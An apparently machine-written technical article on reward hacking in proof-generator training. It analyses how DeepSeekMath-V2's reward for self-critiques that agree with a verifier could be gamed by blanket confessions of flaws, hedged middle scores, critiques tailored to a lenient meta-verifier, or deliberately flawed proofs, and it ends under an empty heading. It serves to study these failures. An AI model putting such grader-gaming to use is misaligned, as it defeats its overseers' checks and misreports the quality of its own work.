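# Degenerate strategies under rewards for agreeing with a proof verifier

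## How a proof generator is paid for judging its own proof

Some AI systems write mathematical proofs in ordinary language and then assess those proofs themselves. During training, a second model grades each proof. The system earns a reward for a good grade, and a second, smaller reward when its own assessment agrees with that grade. The smaller reward is meant to teach the system to check its own work, so that it can fix the gaps it finds in a proof or tell the reader about those it can't fix.

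But someone can agree with a grader without checking the work. A student who expects to fail every exam could write "this is wrong" under each answer without rereading it, and would agree with the examiner most of the time. A degenerate strategy is a way to earn a reward without having the ability that its designers wanted it to teach.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward of this kind, along with its weights and the prompts (written instructions) for each model involved. The paper is named after its system, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025. Four days later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) described an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose training included the same proof dataset and reward method.

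### Why the grader is a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and shifting it toward the kind that score higher. When a math problem has a numerical answer, a short program can score the model's answer by comparing it with the correct one. DeepSeek trained its earlier reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, this way. Shao and colleagues object that a correct answer can come from flawed logic or lucky errors, and that a problem asking for a proof may have no final answer to compare. They add that models trained this way are poor judges of proofs and often accept incorrect ones with obvious flaws.

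Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and a proof that compiles is correct. Proofs in ordinary language, such as those written at a mathematical olympiad, do not compile, so a person or a model has to read them. Models are cheaper than people but less reliable. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in reliability using 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with errors planted on purpose. Two human annotators marked the solutions from 0 to 7. Their agreement was 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. None of the 20 models in the study did as well. The human marks were also an imperfect standard, since the annotators gave identical marks to only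 58 percent of the solutions, though 85 percent of their marks were within one point of each other.

An unreliable grader does limited harm if it only marks finished work. It is more dangerous as a source of reward, because training will steer a model toward whatever the grader overvalues. This is called reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines it as exploiting flaws or biases in a reward function, so that a model scores highly without being aligned with what people intended. A more recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), defines it slightly more harshly, as behaviour that maximises the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the real objective.

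When DeepSeek trained R1 with a learned model of helpfulness as the grader, the reward kept rising while R1's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. This happened in general helpfulness training and did not involve proofs. DeepSeek had avoided learned graders altogether for reasoning tasks, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives their susceptibility to reward hacking as a reason. Ten months later, the company built a learned grader for proofs, because it could not grade them by comparing final answers.

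### The verifier and the meta-verifier

The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the defects it finds, and gives a score $s$. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a critical gap scores 0. A proof that cites a result from a paper without proving it cannot score 1. To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, had another DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's, so it received 0.5 for giving a score of 0.5 to a proof that the mathematician had scored 0.

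As its designers acknowledge, that scheme let the verifier earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the defects. They added a meta-verifier, a model that reads an analysis of a proof and checks whether the defects named there exist and justify the score. It learned to reproduce mathematicians' ratings of a set of the verifier's analyses. The verifier's reward then became the closeness of its score to the expert's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. On held-out proofs the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Evidently, some of the earlier correct scores had come with bad reasons. The 0.96 may be somewhat inflated, because the meta-verifier supplied the ratings and the verifier had just been trained to raise them.

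After this round, a single model could serve as both verifier and meta-verifier, so the proof generator's training uses one model for both roles, with a different prompt for each.

Shao and colleagues print the meta-verifier's prompt in an appendix, and its scoring rule is lopsided. An analysis scores 0 if none of the defects it lists is real, and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, or if it lists none, the meta-verifier also checks whether the wording is accurate and whether the score given to the proof fits the defects. The analysis gets 1 if it passes both checks and 0.5 otherwise. The meta-verifier does not check positive statements about the proof. Under the prompt, if an analysis describes a proof as entirely accurate, its treatment of errors counts as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof.

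This narrow task is practical because checking whether a named defect exists is easier than searching a proof for defects, and Shao and colleagues found that models also master it from fewer examples. But the meta-verifier can catch only invented defects. It passes a critique that leaves out a real one, so the rest of the reward has to address omissions.

### The reward for the proof and the self-critique

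In the simpler form of the training, the generator's only reward was the verifier's score of its proof. When Shao and colleagues prompted such a generator to write a proof and analyse it in the same response, it tended to claim the proof was correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They do not report how often this happened. The same generator could improve a proof when given outside feedback, so it could repair at least some of the defects it failed to report. The simpler reward did not depend on the analysis, so it gave the generator no incentive to make the analysis accurate.

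The revised training requires the generator to write a proof, followed by a self-critique that ends in a self-score $s'$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The generator's prompt includes the verifier's scoring criteria. It tells the generator to fix as many defects as it can before answering, to give itself a 1 only if it can find no issues, and to be honest about any it could not resolve. It also says that the worst possible response is a wrong solution claimed to be correct. The prompt warns, "You CAN'T cheat! If you cheat, we will know", but this is true only to the extent that the verifier and meta-verifier can detect cheating.

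The reward for the whole response is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \bigl(0.76 \cdot s + 0.24 \cdot (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot m\bigr)$$

The factor $R_{\text{format}}$ checks that both parts follow the required layout, and a response that fails the check earns nothing. The term $0.76 \cdot s$ is the proof reward. The rest is the self-assessment reward, which has two factors. The first, $1 - |s' - s|$, is the closeness measure used to train the verifier, with the verifier's score in place of the expert's. It is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 when the scores are one step apart, and 0 when one score is 1 and the other is 0. The second factor, $m$, is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-critique. Because the two factors are multiplied, a matching score with fabricated reasons earns no more than a mismatched score.

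If the self-critique gets full marks ($m = 1$), the main cases come out as follows.

| Verifier's score $s$ | Self-score $s'$ | Proof reward | Self-assessment reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (half-right) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (half-right) | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
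| 0 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two bottom rows show how the reward discourages over-claiming. A generator with a failed proof gets nothing if it claims success and 0.24 if it admits the failure and the defects it names are real. If only some of them are real, $m$ falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.12. If none are, the reward is zero. For a half-right proof, the difference between an accurate self-score and a self-score of 1 is smaller, 0.62 against 0.50, because 1 is only one step from the correct score. Setting $m = 1$ is realistic for the over-claimed half-right proof, since a self-critique that names no defects and gives a score of 1 satisfies the meta-verifier's rule even if the proof has gaps. The whole penalty therefore comes from the comparison of scores.

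The top two rows reward the generator for recognising when its proof is good. This matters because, after training, the system can revise a proof repeatedly and stops once it gives itself a perfect score. A generator that rejected its correct proofs would keep revising them until it ran out of attempts.

The honest rows of the table show that, when the generator scores itself honestly, turning a wrong proof into a half-right one adds 0.38 to its reward, and so does turning a half-right proof into a correct one. Shao and colleagues say they most hoped for this behaviour, in which the generator finds and resolves as many issues as possible before it finalises its response. The weights also make proof quality count for more than honesty. One step of proof quality is worth 0.38 and the best possible self-assessment is worth 0.24, so a better-scored proof always gets a higher reward than a worse-scored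 one, whatever the generator writes about either. If the weights add up to 1, the same ordering holds for any self-assessment weight below one third.

In these rows, $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, which can be wrong. Suppose the verifier misses a real gap and scores the proof 1, while the generator notices the gap and gives itself 0.5. Even if the meta-verifier accepts the gap as real, the total reward is 0.88, whereas a self-score of 1 would have brought 1.00. The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only to the extent that the verifier is right.

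### How the reward changes the generator

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the rewards to train the generator by comparing several answers to the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, sampled 64 answers to each question; R1's training used 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The original version also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

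Since only differences within a group count, a reward component that is equal for every answer has no effect. Suppose the generator makes four attempts at a problem that is too hard for it, and the verifier scores all four proofs 0. The generator scores three of them 1 and gives the fourth a 0 with a sound critique. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.24, and their average is 0.06, so the candid answer is 0.18 above average and the others are 0.06 below. These differences come entirely from the self-assessment reward, despite its small weight, because the proof reward is the same for all four.

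Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this effect, turning the 0.18 into 1.73. The best answer also gets 1.73 in a group with one correct and correctly scored proof and three answers worth nothing. Admitting failure on a problem where every proof fails is therefore reinforced as strongly as the correct proof in that group. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a version of GRPO without the division, under which the two figures would be 0.18 and 0.75. Shao and colleagues name GRPO and cite the 2024 paper but do not print the formula they used, and whether it includes the division matters for this reward.

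The generator and the verifier also help train each other. In each iteration, the verifier is trained first, and the generator starts from a copy of its weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). The generator therefore begins with considerable skill at grading and with habits close to those of the model that will grade it. Its new proofs are then used to train the next verifier. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of these proofs. The verifier analyses each proof many times, the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a defect, and the proof receives the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support. If no defect is confirmed, the proof is labelled 1, and unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. In the last two iterations, the automatic labels replaced human annotation entirely. Spot checks found that these labels agreed well with expert judgment,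 though the paper doesn't quantify the agreement.

### What the self-scores turned out to be worth

The main evidence that the self-assessments became useful comes from the shortlist of problems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Shao and colleagues ran 32 independent threads for each problem. In each thread, the generator wrote a proof with a self-critique, then kept revising its output until it gave itself a perfect score or used up its attempts (at most eight). The final proofs that the generator had rated highest for each problem scored significantly higher than the average final proof across the threads. The average also improved as the generator got more rounds of revision.

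This is good evidence against the crudest failures. If a generator gave every proof the same self-score, whether 0, 0.5 or 1, its "best" proof would be no better than a random pick. The self-scores must therefore have varied with something that affected the grader's verdicts. The comparison cannot establish that this was mathematical correctness, because the grade was a majority vote over 32 analyses by the final verifier, and the generator had been trained to agree with the verifier. It also does not rule out a degenerate strategy confined to some kinds of problem, such as those where all 32 threads failed.

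In a different experiment, the system searched for proofs at much greater length. It kept a pool of candidate proofs for each problem, checked every candidate 64 times and kept revising the best ones. Mathematicians then judged the highest-scoring proofs. By their marking, the system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that, on the problems the system did not fully solve, the generator typically identified the genuine issues in its proofs. These results are stronger evidence of the system's skill as a checker than of the quality of the self-critique it attaches to a fresh proof, since the checks ran as separate analyses, dozens to a proof.

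Raschka points out in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that the separate verifier and meta-verifier are used only in training. After training, one model writes the proofs, criticises them and decides when to stop, so no second model corrects any bad habits of self-assessment it learned from the reward.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reward. Shao and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.24, and they publish no ablation (a comparison run with the weight changed or the component removed). Since the generator starts from the verifier's weights, it might have learned to grade its own proofs tolerably well with a smaller reward, or one shaped differently. Outsiders cannot easily run the comparison themselves. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) train a small proof model on the grade of the proof alone. They describe the DeepSeekMath-V2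 pipeline as expensive and difficult to reproduce without its training data and reward functions. They also note that it needed human judgments at several stages.

Shao and colleagues report no degenerate strategy in the generator's training, but the reward formula does not rule them out. A generator could report flaws in every proof, give itself a middle score to be safe, write a flawed proof on purpose so that it can correctly judge it as flawed, choose proofs that are easy to grade, or tailor its self-critique to the verifier.

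## Confessing flaws in every proof

Suppose a generator does its best on every problem but cannot tell its good proofs from its bad ones. It must still end each self-critique with a self-score, but it can do no better than give the same score every time. Leaving the middle score aside, it has to choose between always claiming success and always confessing a flaw.

### When a blanket confession pays

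Let the success rate $p$ be the probability that the verifier gives the generator's honest attempt at a problem a score of 1, and assume for simplicity that all other attempts score 0. A generator that always gives itself a 1 agrees with the verifier on a fraction $p$ of its proofs. Its self-critiques name no defects, so the meta-verifier passes them, and the generator receives on average a fraction $p$ of the self-assessment reward.

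A generator that always gives itself a 0 agrees with the verifier on the remaining $1-p$. There it has to name a defect, and it collects the critique quality $m$, the average rating that the meta-verifier gives its critiques of failed proofs. On its correct proofs it collects nothing, because the two scores are a full point apart. Confession therefore pays better when

$$m(1-p) > p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

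The threshold is 1/2 if the critiques of failed proofs list only real defects ($m = 1$), and 1/3 if they mix real defects with imaginary ones ($m = 0.5$). The table gives the share of the self-assessment reward that each habit earns.

| Success rate $p$ | Always scoring itself 1 | Always scoring itself 0, $m = 1$ | Always scoring itself 0, $m = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
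| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Half-right proofs make little difference. Their true score is one step away from either self-score, so at $m = 1$ confessing flaws and claiming success earn the same reward on these proofs. At lower $m$, claiming success earns more.

A generator could name real defects and still be unable to tell a bad proof from a good one, because a long olympiad proof usually has a step or two that looks weak. A generator that always points at the weakest-looking step could often be right when the proof is wrong, but it would report a flaw just as often when the proof is sound.

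A generator with some ability to judge its proofs faces the same threshold for each one, with its own estimate of the probability that the proof is correct in place of $p$. At $m = 1$ this means reporting the likelier verdict, which is reasonable. But on hard problems that verdict is nearly always "wrong", so the generator can report it without reading the proof. At $p = 0.1$, confessing flaws in every proof already earns 90 percent of the self-assessment reward, and perfect self-assessment would add only the remaining 10 percent.

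Shao and colleagues do not publish success rates for their training problems. They prioritized olympiads and team selection tests, and they say that models often cannot write a complete and rigorous proof for International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems in one attempt. Success rates below one half were therefore probably common, at least early in training. The finished system's self-scores are useful, so it does not confess flaws in every proof, but it could still do so habitually on the hardest problems.

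### Why a weight of 0.24 may not contain the habit

A confession earns at most 0.24, while a correct proof earns 0.76. Under GRPO, whether that small weight limits the damage depends on which answers are in the same group.

If eight attempts at one problem all fail, four might confess with a sound critique and receive 0.24, while the other four claim success and receive 0. The average is 0.12, so every reward lies 0.12 above or below it, and the standard deviation is also 0.12. The original version of GRPO divides the differences by the standard deviation, which gives the confessing answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1. (The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages an answer.) With a weight of 1 instead of 0.24, the differences and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, so the weight would cancel out and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Without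 the division, the advantages are +0.12 and −0.12, so the smaller weight does reduce them. The DeepSeekMath-V2 paper doesn't specify which variant was used, so either case could apply.

Correct proofs in the group restore much of the weight's effect, even with the division. Suppose four of the eight proofs are correct and the generator scores them 1, while two of the failures confess and two claim success. The advantages are then about +0.98 for the correct proofs, −0.71 for the failures that confess and −1.25 for the failures that claim success. Confessing still beats claiming success, but by 0.54 instead of 2, and training now discourages the confessed failures too. How strongly the reward encourages confession therefore depends heavily on how often every proof in a group fails.

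Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, describe the same cancelling in a reward for repairing programs. When all answers in a group do equally well on the main reward, only the secondary reward is left after the division, and its weight makes no difference. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, reports a collapse caused by this effect. Yu trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer minus a penalty of up to 0.3 for length. In a group where every answer was wrong, the shortest scored best. Accuracy fell from about 72 percent to an average of 8 percent within 40 training steps, and the answers shrank to a few words or less. Cutting the penalty to 0.1 did not prevent the collapse, but removing the division did, and accuracy ended at 72 percent. On harder problems, a larger model's accuracy fell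 to zero with the division and rose from 51 to 68 percent without it.

A generator that confesses too much would probably degrade less than Yu's model, which collapsed because very short answers leave no room for the solution. When Yu instead rewarded the longest wrong answers, or wrong answers in the proper format, accuracy held up. Confessing is more like these milder cases, because a confession follows a complete proof and leaves it intact. The experiment therefore supports the arithmetic of the all-failed group but gives little reason to expect worse proofs. Yu ran most of the variants only once.

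The push toward confession stops when all answers in a failed group confess, because their rewards are then equal. By then, the habit may be hard to undo. If the generator also confesses after correct proofs and never gives itself a 1, training has no accurate claims of success to reinforce, even though each one would earn 0.24 more.

### Models that call correct programs buggy

The threshold only compares rewards, so it can't show whether a habit learned on hard problems would spread to easy ones, where confession loses reward. The best evidence on this comes from programs. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026) reports experiments in which a model reads a short Python function and its specification and decides whether the function is correct. The model answers either CORRECT, or BUGGY with a counterexample, an input on which the function should fail. A checker runs the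 function on that input and compares the result with a reference solution's.

Half of the training functions were correct, and the rest were copies with one change that introduced a bug. The answer CORRECT earned a fixed reward $b = 0.3$ on any function, because the experiment was meant to represent bugs that tests miss. A counterexample that the checker accepted earned $r$, which varied between runs, and everything else earned 0.

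Bottman and Oblomkov were mainly studying bluffing, which here means calling a buggy function correct to collect the sure 0.3. Write $p_c$ for the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts. On a buggy function, a bluff earns $b$ and an honest attempt earns $p_c r$ on average, so a GRPO group that contains both favours honesty when

$$\frac{p_c\, r}{b} > 1.$$

They tested this condition with two models on the Python task, four versions of a logical deduction task, and math problems where a model could answer "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, meaning that the model almost stopped making honest attempts. Runs below 1 usually collapsed, but some models escaped because training improved their attempts quickly enough to lift the ratio above 1 before the attempts died out. The "race" in the paper's title is between this improvement and collapse. A control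 on the deduction task rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate as at the start of the checked runs. Better attempts therefore earned no extra reward, and every control run below 1 collapsed.

The condition ignores the correct functions, on which CORRECT is the right answer. Training on one function also shifts the model's verdict on others. In the two code models, an update from buggy functions moved the verdict on correct functions about as far as the verdict on buggy ones. Early in training, the correct functions therefore pull the model toward CORRECT on all functions, so honesty rises from the start only if the ratio exceeds $1 + \kappa$, where $\kappa$ measures that pull. This threshold was about 2.1 for the code models. The pull fades as the model becomes confident in its verdicts on the correct functions.

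The coupling also works in the other direction. If the reward for counterexamples is very high, the buggy functions push the model toward BUGGY more strongly than the correct functions push it away, and the model begins to call correct functions buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements made before training that this would happen above a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2.

At a ratio of 2, the two models judged 79 and 78 percent of correct functions to be correct after training, compared with 80 and 74 percent before. At a ratio of 3, the figures dropped to 13 and 30 percent within 40 steps and had recovered only to 45 and 52 percent by step 100. In the same two runs, the models recognised 93 and 87 percent of buggy functions, so a designer who measured only how often a model admits real errors would have seen an improvement.

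Throughout training, answering BUGGY on a correct function earned 0 and answering CORRECT earned 0.3. The models still made these false accusations because they had learned to accuse on other functions. By analogy, a generator could confess on problems it usually solves if the problems it usually fails dominate its training. Another run trained a model on buggy functions alone, at a ratio of only 1.25, and after 30 steps the model called none of the correct functions correct. None of these runs divided by the standard deviation, so accusations can spread to correct functions without that step. The code results come from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and each setting had a single run.

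A counterexample and a confession both support the verdict "wrong" with a specific defect that a checker can examine, and neither can be valid if the work is right. The check on a counterexample is more reliable, because running a function settles whether the counterexample works. The meta-verifier that checks a confession is a model reading prose, and it may accept a vague or mistaken complaint about a failed proof. If it does, $m$ rises, and so does the threshold for confession.

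The alternative to confessing is also rewarded differently. In the Python task, CORRECT earned 0.3 without a check. In DeepSeekMath-V2, claiming success on a failed proof earns nothing. This removes the incentive to bluff that Bottman and Oblomkov mainly studied, but it leaves confession with no rewarded alternative on a failed proof. Their reasoning about the ceiling roughly carries over. A confession gains $m$ on failed proofs and loses 1 on correct ones, in units of the self-assessment reward. If an update moves the generator's verdict equally on all its proofs, false confessions spread when $m(1-p) > p$, the threshold derived earlier. The parallel is loose because a group in the Python task holds several verdicts on one function, while a group in proof training holds verdicts on different proofs. A proof generator also writes the work it judges, so it could fail deliberately.

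Zhan and colleagues observed a related behavior in models that repair code. They trained models only on programs with bugs and rewarded them when the repaired program passed its tests. Then they asked the models to fix 1,512 correct programs. Training reduced the share of these programs that the models left unchanged from 30.6 to 19.3 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 36.6 to 30.7 percent for one with 9 billion, and from 31.1 to 26.9 percent for one with 27 billion. The reward gave no credit for inventing a bug in correct code, but the training data included no programs that the models should have left alone.

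A model can also reject more true statements while getting better overall at telling true from false. *Euston* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to flag false mathematical statements. Its balanced accuracy, which gives true and false statements equal weight, rose from 29.5 to 63.75 percent. But as Bottman and Oblomkov point out, the share of true statements it labeled false rose from 38.5 to 51.5 percent.

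Some rewards push a model toward approving its answers rather than calling them wrong. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the model's own verdict on its answers supplies the reward, and training without safeguards tends toward approving everything. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the generator's self-score is rewarded only if it agrees with a separate verifier, so a generator that cannot judge its work tends toward whichever verdict the verifier gives more often.

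### What could discourage false confessions

DeepSeekMath-V2 already uses a meta-verifier to reward reports of defects only when the defects exist. This check has no effect on a correct proof, because a self-score of 0 already makes the self-assessment reward zero. It can lower the reward only on failed proofs, where a generator that reports defects at random gets a low $m$. The threshold falls to 1/3 at $m = 0.5$ and to 1/11 at $m = 0.1$. But a generator that can find real defects in its failed proofs keeps an $m$ near 1, and the check doesn't stop it from inventing defects in the correct ones.

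A low $m$ also has a drawback. It reduces the reward for confessing but not for claiming success, because a claim of success does not have to be supported by defects. At $m = 0.5$, a generator that gives a proof a 40 percent chance of being right receives on average 0.4 of the self-assessment reward for claiming success and 0.3 for confessing, so the reward favours a claim that is probably false. A stricter meta-verifier would therefore reduce some false confessions but increase over-claiming, the problem that the self-assessment reward was meant to solve.

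The experiments on code repair are more encouraging about rewarding real defects. Zhan and colleagues based one third of the reward on whether each edit repaired a real fault and how many of the edited lines were necessary. The three models then left 48.0, 51.6 and 45.8 percent of the correct programs untouched, well above their starting levels, although they still never saw a correct program in training. Their written reasoning suggests that they did this by considering more possible bugs. On correct programs, the 9-billion-parameter model proposed far more possible bugs than before training, and it was more likely to leave a program alone when it had considered more of them. This is close to the self-examination that the proof reward is meant to teach.

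The success was partial, since about half of the correct programs still received an unnecessary edit. When a trained model finished its reasoning confidently before reaching the length limit, it edited 85 to 99 percent of the correct programs, so most of those it left unchanged were ones on which it had not settled on a verdict. The check was also more reliable than a meta-verifier's, because it ran tests on each repair.

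A penalty for false confessions directly discourages a model from confessing flaws in correct proofs. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, trained models on puzzles and competition problems, some of which contained a contradiction and had no solution. A right answer scored 1, as did recognising an unsolvable problem, while declaring a solvable problem unsolvable scored −0.5. They needed the penalty because the training set had 289 unsolvable problems alongside 348 solvable ones. Without it, a model that rejected everything would score 289 points in one pass through the set, and a model that attempted everything would have to solve 83 percent of the solvable problems to match that. The penalty lowers the score for rejecting everything to 115 and the solve rate needed to match it to 33 percent.

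The full method also rewarded the model for declining problems beyond its ability. It raised the share of unsolvable problems that a 4-billion-parameter model recognised from 38.8 to 87.5 percent, and the share of solvable problems it solved from 43.4 to 69.4 percent. The penalty's effect depended on the mix of training problems. When Peng and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the unsolvable problems, the model stopped refusing altogether.

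A similar penalty would fit into DeepSeekMath-V2's formula. Suppose that a self-score of 0 on a proof the verifier scores 1 cost an extra $0.24k$. The threshold for confession would then be

$$p < \frac{m}{1+m+k}.$$

At $m = 1$, a penalty of $k = 0.5$ lowers it from 1/2 to 2/5. Lowering it to 1/4 takes $k = 2$, but a correct proof with a false confession then gets a reward of 0.28, less than half of what a half-right proof gets when scored honestly, so the formula would no longer guarantee that a better proof gets a higher reward. The penalty also doesn't help in a group where every proof fails, because that group has no false confessions to penalise.

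Choosing problems of medium difficulty makes those groups rarer. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model to write olympiad proofs. NVIDIA kept only the problems that the model had solved in one to three of four attempts, which left 9,597. Qu and colleagues dropped the problems that their small model never solved and those it solved at least 70 percent of the time. The model then failed all 16 attempts on only 2 to 3 percent of the remaining problems. Neither team was trying to prevent false confessions. Qu and colleagues rewarded only the proof, and NVIDIA had removed the self-assessment reward from DeepSeek's design, so their results cannot show whether the filter would prevent false confessions.

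The filter would probably help only in part. A problem solved in one of four attempts has an estimated success rate of about 0.25, which is below the threshold at both $m = 1$ and $m = 0.5$. At $m = 1$, always confessing flaws on such problems still earns three times as much self-assessment reward as always claiming success. Four attempts are also a small sample, so a problem with a true success rate of 0.1 has a 34 percent chance of being solved at least once and passing the filter. As the generator improves, its success rate on many of these problems will rise above the threshold, but it can benefit from that only if it still sometimes claims success.

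A designer can also discard failed groups during training. Moshkov and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which replaces groups in which every answer has zero advantage. When the reward depends only on the proof, this removes the groups in which every proof fails. With a self-assessment reward, it would miss many of them, because answers that confess failure and answers that over-claim receive different rewards. Yu tested this problem by running the same training with two filters. Accuracy ended at 16 percent when the filter used the total reward and at 76 percent when it used only the correctness of the answers. In proof training, the filter would have to use the verifier's score alone. The generator would then not be trained to admit failure on problems where all its attempts fail, though groups containing both failed and correct proofs would still reward it for telling them apart.

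Filtering by difficulty also limits how much reward the generator can earn by recognising hard problems instead of checking its proofs. Suppose the generator solves half of the training problems 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. It could earn 90 percent of the self-assessment reward without checking any proofs, by claiming success on the easy problems and confessing flaws on the hard ones. If all success rates were between 25 and 75 percent, the same strategy would earn at most 75 percent of the reward, and the generator could earn the rest only by examining its proofs.

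## Giving a middle score to be safe

A generator that can't tell whether its proof is correct can score it 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. That score differs from the verifier's by at most 0.5, so it earns at least half of the self-assessment reward if the meta-verifier fully accepts the self-critique. A score of 0.5 is meant for proofs with minor flaws, but the scale has no score for "I can't tell", so the generator may use 0.5 for that too. Shao and colleagues report no such hedging, and they don't publish how often their generator chose each self-score.

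### When the middle score earns most

Let $q_0$, $q_{0.5}$ and $q_1$ be the generator's probabilities that the verifier will score its proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Leaving critique quality aside for now, the average value of $1-|s'-s|$ is

- $q_0 + 0.5\,q_{0.5}$ for a self-score of 0,
- $0.5 + 0.5\,q_{0.5}$ for a self-score of 0.5,
- $q_1 + 0.5\,q_{0.5}$ for a self-score of 1.

All three expressions contain the term $0.5\,q_{0.5}$, so only $q_0$, 0.5 and $q_1$ need comparing. The middle score is best when neither extreme has a probability above one half. The best self-score is therefore the median of the generator's beliefs, the point with at most half of the probability on either side, rather than the mean. This is an instance of an old result, which Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. A forecaster minimises the average absolute error by reporting the median and the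 average squared error by reporting the mean.

If the verifier only ever gives 0 or 1, a self-score of 0.5 always earns 0.5 and never beats the better extreme. But if the verifier gives 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, a self-score of 0.5 earns 0.65 on average and either extreme earns 0.50. Hedging therefore helps only if the verifier gives 0.5 fairly often. Its training may encourage this, because the same closeness formula rewarded it for matching the mathematicians' scores, so it could also earn more by answering 0.5 when uncertain.

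A squared penalty, $1-(s'-s)^2$, makes hedging more attractive on this scale, because missing by half a point loses only a quarter as much reward as missing by a full point.

| Probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 | Penalty | Self-score 0 | Self-score 0.5 | Self-score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0, 0.40 | absolute | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.60, 0, 0.40 | squared | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | absolute | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
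| 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | squared | 0.575 | 0.825 | 0.575 |

When the outcome can only be 0 or 1, the middle score always earns 0.75, while the extreme scores earn $p$ and $1-p$ on average. The middle score is therefore the best choice for every $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75.

The meta-verifier makes hedging harder. A self-critique that gives 0.5 without naming a defect loses half its reward, because its score doesn't fit its findings. In the example with probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, this cuts the expected reward for hedging from 0.65 to 0.325. A generator that hedges has to name a minor defect to avoid the penalty.

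If the proof has a fatal flaw, a critique that names only a real but minor omission still passes, because the meta-verifier ignores defects the critique leaves out. If the proof is correct, the meta-verifier should reject the claimed defect. If it always does, and critiques of flawed proofs always pass, the hedge earns $0.5\,q_0 + q_{0.5}$. That is 0.475 in the example, slightly less than the 0.50 for claiming success. Under these assumptions, the middle score earns the most only if $q_1$ is below one third and $q_{0.5}$ exceeds $q_0$. In that case 0.5 is also the most likely score, so giving it is hardly a hedge.

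A lenient meta-verifier restores the incentive to hedge. In the same example, hedging becomes the better strategy again once the meta-verifier gives quibbles about correct proofs an average rating above one seventh. A meta-verifier could easily be that lenient, since mathematicians disagree about which details a proof may omit.

*$V_1$* (2026) reports hedging in a model trained to write programs and compare them in pairs. The model gives each program a score from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The correct score is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Without a safeguard, the model learned to give every program a middle score such as 0.5, which the paper calls the "Safe Bet Collapse". With an absolute penalty and pass-or-fail outcomes, a middle score can at best tie with the better of 0 and 1, but it is only slightly worse when the model can hardly tell good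 programs from bad. With a squared penalty, a middle score is the best choice for such a model.

*$V_1$* guarded against hedging by rewarding a score only if it was within 0.2 of the correct one. On DeepSeekMath-V2's scale, this would mean rewarding only exact matches. The best self-score would then be the one most likely to be correct, and in the example a hedge would earn 0.30, compared with 0.35 for either extreme. But on hard problems, a generator that cannot judge its proofs would switch from the hedge to the blanket confession, giving itself 0 every time.

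### What hedging costs after training

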